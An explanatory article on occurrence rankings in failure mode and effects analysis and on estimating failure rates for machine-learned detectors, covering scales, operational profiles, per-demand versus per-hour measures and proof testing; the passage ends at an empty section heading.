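# Occurrence ranking for AI systems in safety analysis: estimating how often a learned system fails

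## What is an occurrence ranking and what is it used for?

An occurrence ranking is a score, usually from 1 to 10, for how often a particular cause of failure is likely to arise in a product or process. Engineers enter it in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a worksheet in which a team lists the ways a design could fail, works out what each failure would cause, and decides which weaknesses to fix first. The US military wrote procedures for this kind of analysis in 1949, NASA's contractors were using versions of it by the early 1960s, and carmakers took it up in the 1970s.

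The best-known rules for filling in the worksheet come from the car industry. Two American bodies publish them, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and SAE International (as standard J1739). AIAG's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2008), a manual for suppliers to Chrysler, Ford and General Motors, describes the analysis as a "before-the-event" action, which a team should carry out before the product or process goes into use. The occurrence column therefore holds a forecast, which the team usually makes when it has the least data about the product or process.

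### One row, from function to controls

*AIAG VDA DFMEA for Practitioners* (2019), a course book from the training firm Omnex, uses a car's disc brakes as an example. The brakes' function is to stop the vehicle on demand. The team makes this measurable by requiring the car to stop within 70 metres from 100 km/h on dry pavement. A failure mode is a specific way of missing the requirement. The car may not stop at all, it may stop too late, or the brakes may come on when nobody has applied them.

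The effect of "vehicle does not stop" is what the driver and everyone nearby would suffer, at worst a collision. One possible cause is that the mechanical linkage between the brake pedal and the pads breaks because the design lets corrosion weaken it. The row then lists the controls already in place. A prevention control, here designing the linkage to a material standard, makes the cause less likely. A detection control, here an environmental stress test, is meant to find the problem before the design goes into production.

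The team scores the row three times, each time from 1 to 10. The severity ranking (S) rates the worst effect, and a failure that affects the safe operation of the vehicle gets a 10. The occurrence ranking (O) rates how likely the cause is to arise and produce the failure mode, with the prevention controls taken into account. The detection ranking (D) rates the tests and reviews, and its scale runs backwards: 10 means that no control would find the problem, 1 that the controls almost certainly would. The product of the scores is the risk priority number (RPN):

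RPN = S × O × D

The risk priority number (RPN) can run from 1 to 1,000. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Severity, Occurrence, and Detection Criteria for Design FMEA*, a quick-reference card last revised in 2002, has a sample row in which the failure is an FMEA done badly because the team lacks expertise. The row scores 10 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 2 for detection, which multiply to an RPN of 100. Bringing in an expert facilitator lowers occurrence to 2 and the RPN to 40. Severity stays at 10 because a bad analysis would still do as much harm if it happened.

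The direction of the detection scale can confuse readers who learn about FMEA from the machine-learning literature. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the scale as running from least to most likely to be detected, and also treats a higher RPN as a higher risk. A team that followed both literally would move the failures it was most likely to detect towards the top of its list.

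The RPN has lost support, partly because multiplying ranks is mathematically questionable. AIAG's 2008 manual advised against using it as the main measure of risk. In 2019 AIAG and the German carmakers' association, VDA, issued a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with "action priority" (AIAG, 2019). This is a set of lookup tables that turn the severity, occurrence and detection scores into a high, medium or low need for action, so teams still have to assign an occurrence ranking.

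### The scale and its unit

The automotive occurrence scale has several versions. The table compares the design scale on the FAMU-FSU card with one from iGrafx's *FMEA Risk Priority Ranking Reference*, a software vendor's help page that attributes its scale to AIAG.

| Rank | Wording on the card | FAMU-FSU College of Engineering: failures per 1,000 vehicles or items over design life | iGrafx: possible failure rate |
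|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Very high: persistent failures | 100 or more | 1 in 2 |
| 9 | Very high | 50 | 1 in 3 |
| 8 | High: frequent failures | 20 | 1 in 8 |
| 7 | High | 10 | 1 in 20 |
| 6 | Moderate: occasional failures | 5 | 1 in 80 |
| 5 | Moderate | 2 | 1 in 400 |
| 4 | Moderate | 1 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 3 | Low: relatively few failures | 0.5 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 2 | Low | 0.1 | 1 in 150,000 |
| 1 | Remote: failure is unlikely | 0.01 or less | 1 in 1,500,000 |

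A rate of 1 in 2,000 is rank 3 on the card and rank 4 in the vendor's table. Carl Carlson, who wrote a book on FMEA, ranks the same rate 5 in Accendo Reliability's *The Scale from Remote to Certain*, using AIAG's 2008 scale. An occurrence ranking of 4 therefore means almost nothing unless the table it came from is given with it. Even then, Carlson treats the ranking as a relative number for ordering causes within one analysis. Omnex warns against comparing one team's ratings with another's, even when the products look identical.

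The meaning of an occurrence ranking depends on the unit of count. The card counts vehicles, or items, over their design life, so a car whose brake linkage snaps in its first week counts the same as one whose linkage snaps in its sixth year. An FMEA of a manufacturing process counts over production instead. In Carlson's example, a hardening machine with the wrong electrical settings for the part leaves 1 shaft in 100,000 too soft, a rate ranked 3. Hospitals have adapted the occurrence column to measure frequency over time. In the scale from *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability*, a 10 means more than once in an eight-hour nursing shift and a 2 means once in six years.

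Converting one of these units into another requires knowing how heavily people use the system. The 2019 handbook originally included an alternative design table for time-based failure predictions, but AIAG (2020) removed it in a list of corrections. For a safety device, another possible unit is the demand, an event that requires the device to act, such as a person walking up to a machine.

### Why the ranking belongs to the cause

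Teams have argued about whether occurrence describes the failure mode, its effect or its cause. Carlson reports that most FMEA standards attach it to the cause. They do so because a single rating for the failure mode would not show which cause deserves the engineers' time. For example, a cable may break because someone chose a material that corrodes, or because it is too thin and cracks from fatigue. Omnex therefore gives each cause its own line and occurrence rating.

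Under this convention, the team assesses how likely the cause and the failure mode are to be present together at some point in the design life, not what happens once the cause is there. Carlson explained this on Accendo Reliability to a reader who had argued that "wrong material specified" should always rank 10, because the part is then bound to fail. A wrong material may be certain to corrode and still deserve a low rank, because the company checks its specifications and seldom gets one wrong.

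### Faults, failures and learned systems

"Error", "fault" and "failure" have separate meanings in safety work. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, takes definitions from an international vocabulary for software engineering, but notes that definitions vary between standards. An error is either a human action that produces an incorrect result or a wrong state of the system. A fault is the form an error takes in the software. A failure happens when the system can no longer perform a required function, or cannot perform it within specified limits.

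Most of the AI systems discussed here are classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "person" or "no person". Engineers train these classifiers on many labelled examples rather than writing their rules by hand. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly match the labels. An inference is one run of the trained model on one input, such as a camera frame. The model produces a score for each class, and a threshold usually turns the score into an answer. If the model processes every frame from a camera that delivers 30 frames a second, it makes 108,000 inferences an hour. A failure rate of 1 in 2,000 inferences would then mean 54 wrong answers an hour, whereas "1 in 2,000" on the car scales means one bad vehicle among 2,000 over their whole lives.

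Suppose the people who label the training pictures overlook anyone who is crouching. That is the error. The trained model then responds weakly to crouching figures, which is the fault, and it may sit there for months without consequence. The failure comes when somebody crouches in front of the machine and the detector reports an empty floor. (Machine-learning engineers also use "error" for any single wrong output, which may or may not amount to a failure of the system around the model.)

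Safety engineers also classify failures by cause. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation or disturbance, such as a cracked solder joint or radiation upsetting a chip. Engineers cannot predict when a particular unit will fail, but they can measure a failure rate across many units and quote a mean time between failures. A systematic failure comes from a flaw in the specification, design, data or software, and it recurs whenever its triggering conditions recur. Replacing the system with a new copy does not help, because the copy has the same flaw. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, states that only a change to the design, documentation or something similar can remove the cause.

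The missed crouching person is a systematic failure. Khlaaf concludes from this distinction that FMEA does not suit AI-based systems, because it was developed for parts with measured failure rates and examines components one by one, whereas a learned system's problems lie in its design and in how the whole system behaves. The objection has merit, but automotive practice is looser than it implies. A linkage that corrodes because of a poor design choice also has a systematic cause, and teams have ranked such causes for decades by judging how often similar designs turned out to be wrong. Khlaaf's own framework also rates how often hazards occur. Its example hazard, a language model whose text is biased against some groups, has a likelihood of "occasional", between one in a thousand and one in ten.

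Practitioners are less dismissive of the worksheet. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who assess ethical and social risks at machine-learning companies, and concluded that FMEA could give this work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. The interviews covered first impressions of the method as a whole, so they do not show that anyone can fill in the occurrence column well.

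The safety integrity level (SIL) also treats random and systematic failures differently. A safety function is an action that a control system must take to keep people from harm, such as stopping a press when a hand comes near. Its SIL is one of four grades of required reliability, with 4 the strictest, and engineers set it according to how much the function has to reduce the risk. Unlike an occurrence ranking, which predicts how often something will go wrong, a SIL is a requirement for how well a function must perform. Each grade sets a numerical limit on dangerous random hardware failures. Systematic failures have no comparable rate to limit, so for them the grade mainly determines how carefully people must specify, build and check the system.

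### The missing history

In practice, teams base their occurrence rankings mostly on past experience. *Understanding AIAG-VDA's FMEA Process and Approach* (Rowzee, 2020) lists records to consider alongside the prevention controls, including field failures, warranty claims and failures in design testing. Carlson adds the degree of change since the last product. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) recommends starting each new analysis from a baseline FMEA that stores the lessons of earlier developments. The wording of the scales also refers to past experience. In Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a process is ranked 4, 5 or 6 if it resembles earlier processes that failed occasionally.

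Occurrence ranking was already difficult for new mechanical parts. In *A Tool for Ensuring Consistent Occurrence Ranking in FMEAs*, Itabashi-Campbell (2008) described how rankings vary widely between and within projects when a part has no field data and a team falls back on verbal criteria or "feel". Itabashi-Campbell proposed a multiple-choice questionnaire that calculates the rank from the answers. This usefully makes teams more consistent, but their rankings can still be wrong about the failure rate.

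The 2019 handbook bases the occurrence rank directly on experience with the design. In the version that Omnex reproduces, the main design scale has no failure rates. A 2 is for a mature, almost identical design with long exposure in the field. A 10 is for the first use of a new technology anywhere, without operating experience, or for use under uncontrolled conditions. AIAG's 2020 corrections confirm that the rank can fall as validation work proceeds.

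A newly trained model in a new application would start at or near the top of that scale. The high ranking is a reasonable warning, but it reflects how little the team knows rather than how often the model fails. A detector that misses one person in a million and one that misses every third person could both start at 10. An earlier model doesn't supply the missing history as an earlier brake linkage would, because retraining on new data changes the weights. The team can look up how the old model performed, but it cannot assume that the new one will fail in the same situations or at the same rate.

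## Can a trained model have a failure rate, and what makes its failures sporadic?

Engineers disagree about whether a trained model can have a failure rate. A model doesn't wear out as a solder joint does, and a detector with fixed weights should give the same answer every time it processes the same picture. But people who run such detectors do see sporadic failures, which are brief, irregular, far apart and hard to reproduce. A detector can work for weeks, miss someone for a second, and then detect an engineer who walks the same route the next morning.

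### Four sources of sporadic failure

One source of sporadic failures is a transient hardware fault, in which the computer briefly malfunctions and then recovers. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from companies such as Airbus, Renault and the French railways, gives the example of a single event upset, in which radiation disturbs an electronic component. *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* (Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas, 2024) adds hardware failures that come and go with temperature or humidity. Replaying the camera picture will not reproduce the failure, because the picture did not cause it. A rate per hour makes sense for these faults, as it does for other random hardware failures.

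The model may also have a blind spot, a rare kind of input that it always gets wrong. Ordinary software has the same problem. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) describes two faults behind them. One appeared only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, which took practice. In the other, the program added 1 to a variable instead of setting it to a fixed value, so the variable occasionally overflowed to zero and the program skipped its safety checks. Both faults were there from the start, but the machine seemed to fail at random to an outsider.

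Anyone who knows the trigger can reproduce such a failure, but the trigger is hard to find because it may depend on something nobody recorded, such as the activity of other programs on the same computer (Littlewood, 2000, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*). If a detector's camera frames were saved, the detector will miss the person again every time the frame is replayed. Without the saved frames, an engineer has to guess whether the cause was the person's posture, the bag they were carrying or the light. The failure rate for a blind spot therefore measures how often its trigger occurs.

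Borderline inputs are different, because the model is right about them some of the time. Suppose a detector reports a person when its score reaches 0.50, and someone standing still in poor light scores 0.51 in one frame and 0.49 in the next because noise in the camera's sensor has changed a few pixels. Bishop, writing on a mailing list for system safety engineers, noted that a fixed threshold applied to a real-world measurement can have more than one "correct" response, which makes embedded systems awkward to test. Either response is correct for a pressure reading exactly at its limit, but the detector should report the person in both frames. It gives the same answer every time a saved frame is replayed, but when the scene is staged again it misses the person only some of the time. The useful figure is the share of these repeated trials in which it misses.

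The last source of sporadic failures is deliberate randomness. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the program around it usually draws one at random using those probabilities, so the same question may get a right answer nine times and a wrong one the tenth. Kästner (2015) distinguished software that reacts predictably to random inputs from software that may react differently to the same input. Text generation with random draws is the second kind, at least as its users experience it.

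Even these failures can often be reproduced. The draws normally come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output is unpredictable in practice. But, as Ladkin and colleagues point out, the same starting value, or seed, always produces the same output. An engineer who has logged the seed and the question can try to replay the wrong answer, though this may fail if the calculation is spread over several processors that affect one another's results.

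| Source | Replaying the saved input | Staging the situation again | What a rate would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient hardware fault | Almost never reproduces the failure | Almost never reproduces it | Faults per hour of operation |
| Blind spot | Reproduces it every time | Reproduces it if the trigger is present | Arrivals of the trigger |
| Borderline input | Reproduces it every time | Reproduces it some of the time | Arrivals of such situations, times the share the model gets wrong |
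| Random draws in the output | Reproduces it with the same seed and computing set-up | Reproduces it some of the time | Arrivals of such requests, times the share of wrong outputs |

### How a deterministic program can fail at random

The usual objection to software failure rates is that programs are deterministic. A given input either always makes a faulty program fail or never does, which seems to leave no room for probability. One engineer on the safety mailing list put it as "the failure is 1".

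Ladkin (2015) answered with a short proof. Take a program that is deterministic but imperfect, and that returns to the same initial state after each output, so that it remembers nothing. Let its inputs arrive at random. Whether the next output is wrong depends entirely on the next input, so it is random too. If F is the set of inputs on which the program fails, and P(x) is the probability that the next input is x, the probability of failure is

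p = sum of P(x) over all x in F

Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, argued the same point from the limits of what people can know. In their view, "systematic" describes how a fault turns into a failure, not when failures will occur. Nobody can predict every future input, and nobody knows which untried inputs will fail, because anyone who did could fix the fault. A user is therefore uncertain about the next failure, and probability describes that uncertainty.

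The formula extends to the other sources. Let q(x) be the chance that the system fails in situation x. For a blind spot q(x) is 1, for a borderline scene or a randomly drawn answer it lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and the total becomes

p = sum of P(x) × q(x) over all situations x

Transient hardware faults need a term of their own, since they strike more or less regardless of what the camera sees.

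The proof is sound, but it establishes only that p exists, not that anyone can measure it or that it stays the same. Ladkin's program has no memory, whereas many detectors combine information from several frames. Successive frames are also so alike that a person missed in one is likely to be missed in the next.

Schäbe and Braband therefore use a more general argument that allows for memory. Each fault in a program produces its own irregular series of failures. When many such series are combined and each contributes failures only rarely, the total approaches a Poisson process, in which failures arrive at a constant average rate and the time since the last failure does not affect when the next one occurs. This requires that outside influences trigger the faults at random, the faults act independently, conditions stay statistically the same over time, and the system restarts after each failure.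 Schäbe and Braband treat a random number generator inside the program like a random outside influence, so the argument also covers generative models.

These conditions can be hard to meet. Suppose a detector has a blind spot for kneeling people that causes nearly all its misses, and a cleaning crew kneels near the machine every Tuesday evening. The misses will then cluster on Tuesday evenings. The detector still has an average hourly failure rate, but that rate is far too low for Tuesday evenings and too high for the rest of the week.

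The dispute over conditions has continued in print. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, objected to treating software as a Bernoulli process, which is a series of independent trials with the same chance of failure each time, like tosses of one biased coin. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that neither their examples nor their other points respected the constraints that define such a process. His reply leaves the mathematics intact, but it also means that an analyst who uses it has to show that the constraints hold for the system at hand, which is difficult for a camera watching a busy workshop.

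### One model, many rates

Because the formula includes P(x), a model has a failure rate only for a given operational profile, meaning the situations in which it is used and how often each one occurs.

In a hypothetical warehouse, 97% of the people who approach a machine are upright and well lit, and a person detector never misses them. Another 2.9% approach against a bright doorway, where it misses 1 in 20. The remaining 0.1% crouch in a way that it always misses. The chance of a miss per approach is 0.029 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.00245, or about 1 in 400. The same detector, with the same weights, is then moved to a repair bay where 5% of people crouch this way and the share against a bright doorway is unchanged. The chance of a miss becomes 0.029 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05145, or about 1 in 19, which is 21 times the chance in the warehouse.

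Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this point about ordinary programs in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They wrote that when people speak of a product's reliability, they mean its reliability "working in a particular environment", and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Test results predict reliability in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of that use.

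The European rocket Ariane 5, for example, reused guidance software from Ariane 4 in a new profile. Schäbe and Braband assume, for illustration, that the software had worked without error in all 116 Ariane 4 missions. Its designers had left a variable for horizontal motion unprotected because its value could not grow too large on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 accelerated faster horizontally, and on its first flight, in 1996, the value overflowed, the main and back-up computers both crashed, and the rocket was lost. Even a perfect record on Ariane 4 would have been almost no help in estimating the software's failure rate on Ariane 5.

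An occurrence figure for a learned system therefore needs to come with a description of the operational profile. How much the profile matters depends on the source of the failures. Moving a detector to another building barely changes how often its chip has an upset, but it can multiply the misses caused by a blind spot.

### Charging model errors to the hardware budget

If a model can have a failure rate, an analyst still has to decide where to count it in the safety analysis. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, propose allotting a model's errors part of the limit that its safety integrity level (SIL) sets for dangerous random hardware failures.

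Braband, of the train maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, start from the observation that machine learning is a form of statistics. Training fits a model to a sample of data, much as a statistician fits a line to points, so the fitted values have sampling error and some decisions will be wrong. The standards assume that careful development makes systematic faults negligible in conventional software, but nobody can assume this about a trained classifier, so its errors have to be included in the calculation.

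Their example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measurement. The measurements of "left" objects follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the classifier answers "right" whenever the measurement is above a threshold z. Suppose that mistaking a "left" object for a "right" one is the dangerous error. Its probability is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the engineers knew m and σ exactly, they could reach α = 0.025 by setting the threshold 1.96 standard deviations above the mean.

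In practice, Braband and Schäbe have to estimate both numbers from training examples, so they replace each estimate with a pessimistic bound and let γ be the probability that the true value lies beyond it. With two bounds, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2γ. They add this to α, which treats the classifier as certain to fail whenever a bound is wrong, so the total for the algorithm is α + 2γ.

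For SIL 1, the least strict level, the probability that the safety function fails dangerously on demand (PFD) must not exceed 0.1. They divide this equally:

0.1 = 0.05 for hardware + 0.05 for the algorithm

0.05 = α + 2γ = 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125

With 100 training examples of "left" objects, the pessimistic bounds that account for uncertainty in m and σ raise the threshold from 1.96 to about 2.6 estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean. More "right" objects then fall below the threshold and get the wrong label, which would mean more false alarms in a real machine.

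Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes a bell curve. It allots half of the algorithm's share to uncertainty about two numbers, whereas an image classifier may have millions of weights, and its images come from a distribution of unknown shape. At SIL 4, the total to divide would be only 0.0001.

Adding α and γ also hides a difference between them. The α part behaves like a failure rate, because each decision involves a new object and occasionally one falls on the wrong side of the threshold. The γ part describes doubt about a finished model. If the bound on m is wrong, it is always wrong, and in every copy of the product. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that γ needs a Bayesian interpretation, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief. The sum is a reasonable figure for how much to trust the next decision, but an operator with 1,000 identical machines should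 not expect the γ part to average out across them.

It is also doubtful that the software itself behaves randomly. Delseny and colleagues describe all machine-learning models as "stochastic by nature" and therefore subject to random as well as systematic errors. But they define random errors as differing results from repeated measurements of the same thing, and a classifier with fixed weights gives the same result each time when given the same input. Chance affects which examples the model is trained on and which inputs it later receives. The running program behaves randomly in their sense only if it uses random draws to produce its output.

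The budget proposal doesn't need that claim, because it can rest on the random-input argument and the fact that a classifier's remaining errors are too frequent to ignore. On this basis, it works well for borderline inputs and random draws, where analysts can estimate the failure rate from repeated trials. For a blind spot, it works only to the extent that someone knows how often the trigger occurs.

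Other analysts have taken similar approaches. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) proposes including a generalization error bound in the risk analysis. This bound is an upper limit, at a stated confidence level, on how often a model errs on new cases like those it was trained on. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses a fault tree to trace a dangerous malfunction in a camera-based emergency braking system back to its possible causes. The tree lists random hardware failures separately from insufficient performance of the learned component. This separation seems wise because engineers would fix the two problems differently.

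*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), a study of driverless freight trains, suggests that classifier errors would matter more than faults in the sensors or in the voting between channels. Under its assumptions, those faults had no significant effect, and a detection module's failure probability was essentially the product of its classifiers' error probabilities. Multiplying these probabilities is valid only if the classifiers err independently. Separate computers rarely suffer the same radiation upset at once, but two models can easily miss the same obstacle, such as a fallen tree under snow, if neither was trained on enough examples of it.

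In a 2019 talk at a German functional safety conference, Putzer proposed a "lambda AI", named after the Greek letter λ that engineers use for failure rates. Braband and Schäbe describe it as similar to a hazard rate and rightly complain that Putzer gave "no concise definition". A usable definition would have to specify the unit of count, the operational profile, and which of the four sources the number includes.

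### The case against a rate

The opposing view is that model errors are systematic and that putting a number on them encourages false confidence. IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, notes that rates of random hardware failure can be quantified with reasonable accuracy, but that systematic failures cannot, because the events leading to them are hard to predict. This is a better objection than "the failure is 1", because someone who makes it can accept that a failure probability exists while doubting that anyone knows it.

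*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, states that a probability can be measured only if the analyst knows the full range of possible outcomes and the structure that generates them. Decades of data nearly meet this condition for a chip. An engineer can run a thousand trials of one borderline scene, or of one question to a language model, and count the failures. Blind spots fall far short of the condition because nobody has a complete list of the situations a camera may meet, and the situations left off the list are also the most likely to be missing from the training data.

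A failure rate measured on a test set can hide this. Delseny and colleagues warn that probabilities measured on a dataset cannot be used directly as safety indicators, and they expect performance to be worse in operation. If a detector misses 1 person in 10,000 in a test that includes no crouching people, that rate is accurate for the test but doesn't establish how often the detector will miss people in the repair bay.

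Drift is gradual change in what a model meets in use, such as new work clothes, a dirtier lens or the low sun of winter. These changes affect P(x) or q(x), so the failure rate changes even though the model stays the same. Retraining can help the model catch up, but Schäbe and Braband say that a component with its bugs fixed usually has to count as a different component and build its own record. Drift has little effect on transient hardware faults, but it can affect all the other sources of sporadic failure.

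A failure rate can still be meaningful, but only for a stated profile and period, and somebody has to keep checking both. Refusing to give a rate also has a drawback. Littlewood argued on the mailing list that society asks how reliable and safe a system is, and that an assurance that good engineers used best practice does not answer the question.

Ricque (2015), another engineer on the list, wrote in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* that when a system fails, either the program departed from its specification, the specification failed to foresee the input, or something went wrong in the hardware. A single probability merges these causes, which matters more for an FMEA worksheet than for a safety target. Someone deciding whether to cross the road in front of a driverless car needs the merged figure, but an FMEA ranks causes separately, and the merged figure doesn't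 show the team what to fix.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argue in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that machine learning brings distinctive faults, such as those in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set, but no distinctive failure modes. Whatever the fault, the result is an incorrect output for some input, as with most software failures, so the existing advice on failure analysis still applies. This distinction helps to show which parts of the worksheet have to change. They also exclude faults that only look new, such as a random change to a connection in a running network, which is a fault in the conventional software that runs the network.

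This works well for detectors, because "person present but not detected" means the same whether the cause is a hardware upset, a blind spot or a borderline score. For generative models, which may give both correct and incorrect outputs for the same input, the worksheet must also record how often the incorrect output appears. Salay and colleagues say that engineers must assume a learned component will fail periodically, and that even an accurate estimate of its true error rate may not match the rate a system experiences over a limited number of inputs. They don't take the comparison with ordinary software as a reason for optimism about failure rates.

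A team can therefore keep its familiar failure modes and add new causes under them, such as "labellers overlooked crouching people" or "training pictures contain no snow". Ranking the occurrence of each cause is harder. The team can count how many people the detector missed in a test, but that count alone doesn't show which misses came from bad labels and which from gaps in the training pictures.

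## Should failures be counted per operating hour or per demand?

Safety engineers count dangerous failures either per demand or per hour of operation. If a model has to act only when something happens, such as a gas leak or a person walking up to a machine, analysts should normally estimate the per-demand figure first. They can then convert it into an hourly figure for any site where they know how often demands occur. Hourly figures are better suited to hardware faults and to models that steer or regulate something continuously.

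### Two measures and three modes

IEC 61508 has a separate measure for each way of counting. The PFD is the average probability that a safety function fails dangerously when a demand arrives, and the PFH is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The P in PFH stands for "probability" because the abbreviation comes from "probability of dangerous failure per hour", a phrase the standard no longer uses. A failure is dangerous if it stops the function from protecting people, so a false alarm that halts a machine doesn't count towards either measure.

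| SIL | PFD (dangerous failures per demand) | Risk reduction | PFH (dangerous failures per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The risk reduction column comes from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop for engineers, and is 1 divided by the PFD. A function with a PFD of 0.001 fails on 1 demand in 1,000, so it makes the hazardous event 1,000 times rarer. According to *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on software statistics, SIL 4 has lower limits because the standard does not let anyone claim better than one failure in 100,000 demands or in a billion hours.

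The right measure depends on how often the function has to act. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, take three modes from IEC 61511, the process-industry version of the standard. In low-demand mode, demands occur at most once a year, and in high-demand mode they occur more often. In continuous mode, the function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation, so there are no separate demands to count. The mode describes the function rather than the computer that runs it. For example, an airbag controller runs whenever the car is on, but most airbags never have to inflate.

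IEC 61508 uses the PFD for low-demand mode and the PFH for high-demand and continuous mode. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Calculation of PFH* explains that railway signalling engineers also use the PFH and sometimes call it the hazard rate. Machine builders count per hour too. The main part of IEC's machinery standard, IEC 62061, covers high-demand and continuous mode, though the standard leaves the design of complex programmable electronics to other standards. In March 2026, ISO's *Safety of machinery* added formulas for the PFH of control systems with one or two channels.

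Frequent demands also leave less time for repairs. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a fault that the system detects at once but that takes 24 hours to repair. If demands come once a week, there is about a 14% chance that one arrives before the repair is finished.

### From demands to hours

Counting failures per demand models them as a Bernoulli process, like a series of coin tosses, so time doesn't appear in the model. A system that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 has the same failure probability per demand whether demands arrive every minute or every decade. Counting failures per hour models them as a Poisson process, whose constant rate of dangerous failures is the PFH.

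To get from one to the other, let D be the number of demands per hour and p the probability of a dangerous failure per demand. Over T hours the function meets D × T demands on average and fails D × T × p of them. Dividing by T gives

dangerous failures per hour = D × p

This is correct as a long-run average even if the failures come in clusters. If demands arrive at random at a steady rate and each fails independently, the failures form a Poisson process. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is then 1 − e^(−Dpt).

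Suppose a model detects gas leaks by sound and misses 1 leak in 200, so p is 0.005. At a plant with two leaks a year, it misses 0.01 leaks a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. At an older plant with 200 leaks a year, it misses one a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ an hour. The hourly failure rate is 100 times higher at the older plant, even though the model and, by assumption, the mix of leaks are the same.

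When demands are rare, an hourly failure rate can make a useless system look acceptable. If the plant has one leak every 12 years, a model that misses every leak fails about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, which is within the PFH band for SIL 1. The same model's probability of failure per demand is 1, the worst possible value.

### Hidden faults and fresh errors

A model's miss rate and a PFD are both probabilities of failure on demand, but the usual PFD calculation is about hardware that fails unnoticed and stays broken. A valve may seize while it is idle, and the fault can stay hidden until the valve is needed or undergoes a proof test, a periodic check for hidden faults.

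Let λ be the rate at which such hidden dangerous faults appear, and τ the time between proof tests. About λτ faults appear per interval, and each stays hidden for τ/2 on average, because it is equally likely to appear early or late. The share of time during which the valve is broken is therefore

PFD ≈ (λτ × τ/2) / τ = λτ/2

This is an unavailability, the average share of time the equipment could not respond. With one hidden fault per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the PFD is about 0.0044, in the SIL 2 band. Monthly tests reduce it to about 0.0004, in the SIL 3 band, because engineers find faults sooner, even though the valve fails just as often.

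More frequent testing does not help a model in the same way. When the leak detector misses a leak because the sound is faint, there was no earlier breakdown for a test to catch. The detector was working a moment before and will work on the next clear leak. Its blind spot is permanent, but a proof test will reveal it only if the test happens to include the trigger. A model that passes on one recorded leak will keep passing if engineers replay that recording every month.

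The chapter on IEC 61508 modes applies this difference to software that restarts between demands. Such software is always available to respond, so its unavailability is zero however often it responds wrongly. The chapter concludes that the Bernoulli failure probability and the standard's average PFD "cannot strictly be compared". The conclusion follows from the definitions, but analysts should not report a PFD of zero for a model that misses 1 leak in 200.

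The notes to the standard's own definition offer a way out. They recognise a further kind of failure, the "genuine on demand" failure, which the demand itself causes. A pump that breaks as it starts up would be one. Its probability depends on the number of demands rather than on elapsed time, and the notes say that tests cannot detect it, so analysts have to include it separately. A model's miss is not quite the same thing, because the demand doesn't damage anything, but it enters the sum in the same way:

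chance that a demand goes unanswered ≈ λτ/2 + p

If the leak detector has p = 0.005 and its hardware has the valve's fault rate, the total probability of failure on demand is about 0.0094 with yearly tests and 0.0054 with monthly ones. More frequent testing cannot bring it below 0.005. An analyst who entered the whole 0.0094 as an ordinary PFD would wrongly expect it to halve if the plant tested twice as often. A total inside the SIL 2 band does not make this a SIL 2 function, because counting model errors against the hardware limits is still only Braband and Schäbe's proposal.

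Some faults around a model do belong in the λτ/2 term. A blocked microphone, a dead camera or the wrong version of the model file can go unnoticed for months, but a simple test will usually expose it. Even hardware tests miss some faults, though. In The 61508 Association's example, the tests on a valve reveal only 85% of its hidden dangerous failures, because nobody checks for internal leaks. Allowing for imperfect tests throughout that system lowers its calculated risk reduction factor from 717 to 295.

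### An unsettled choice when demands are frequent

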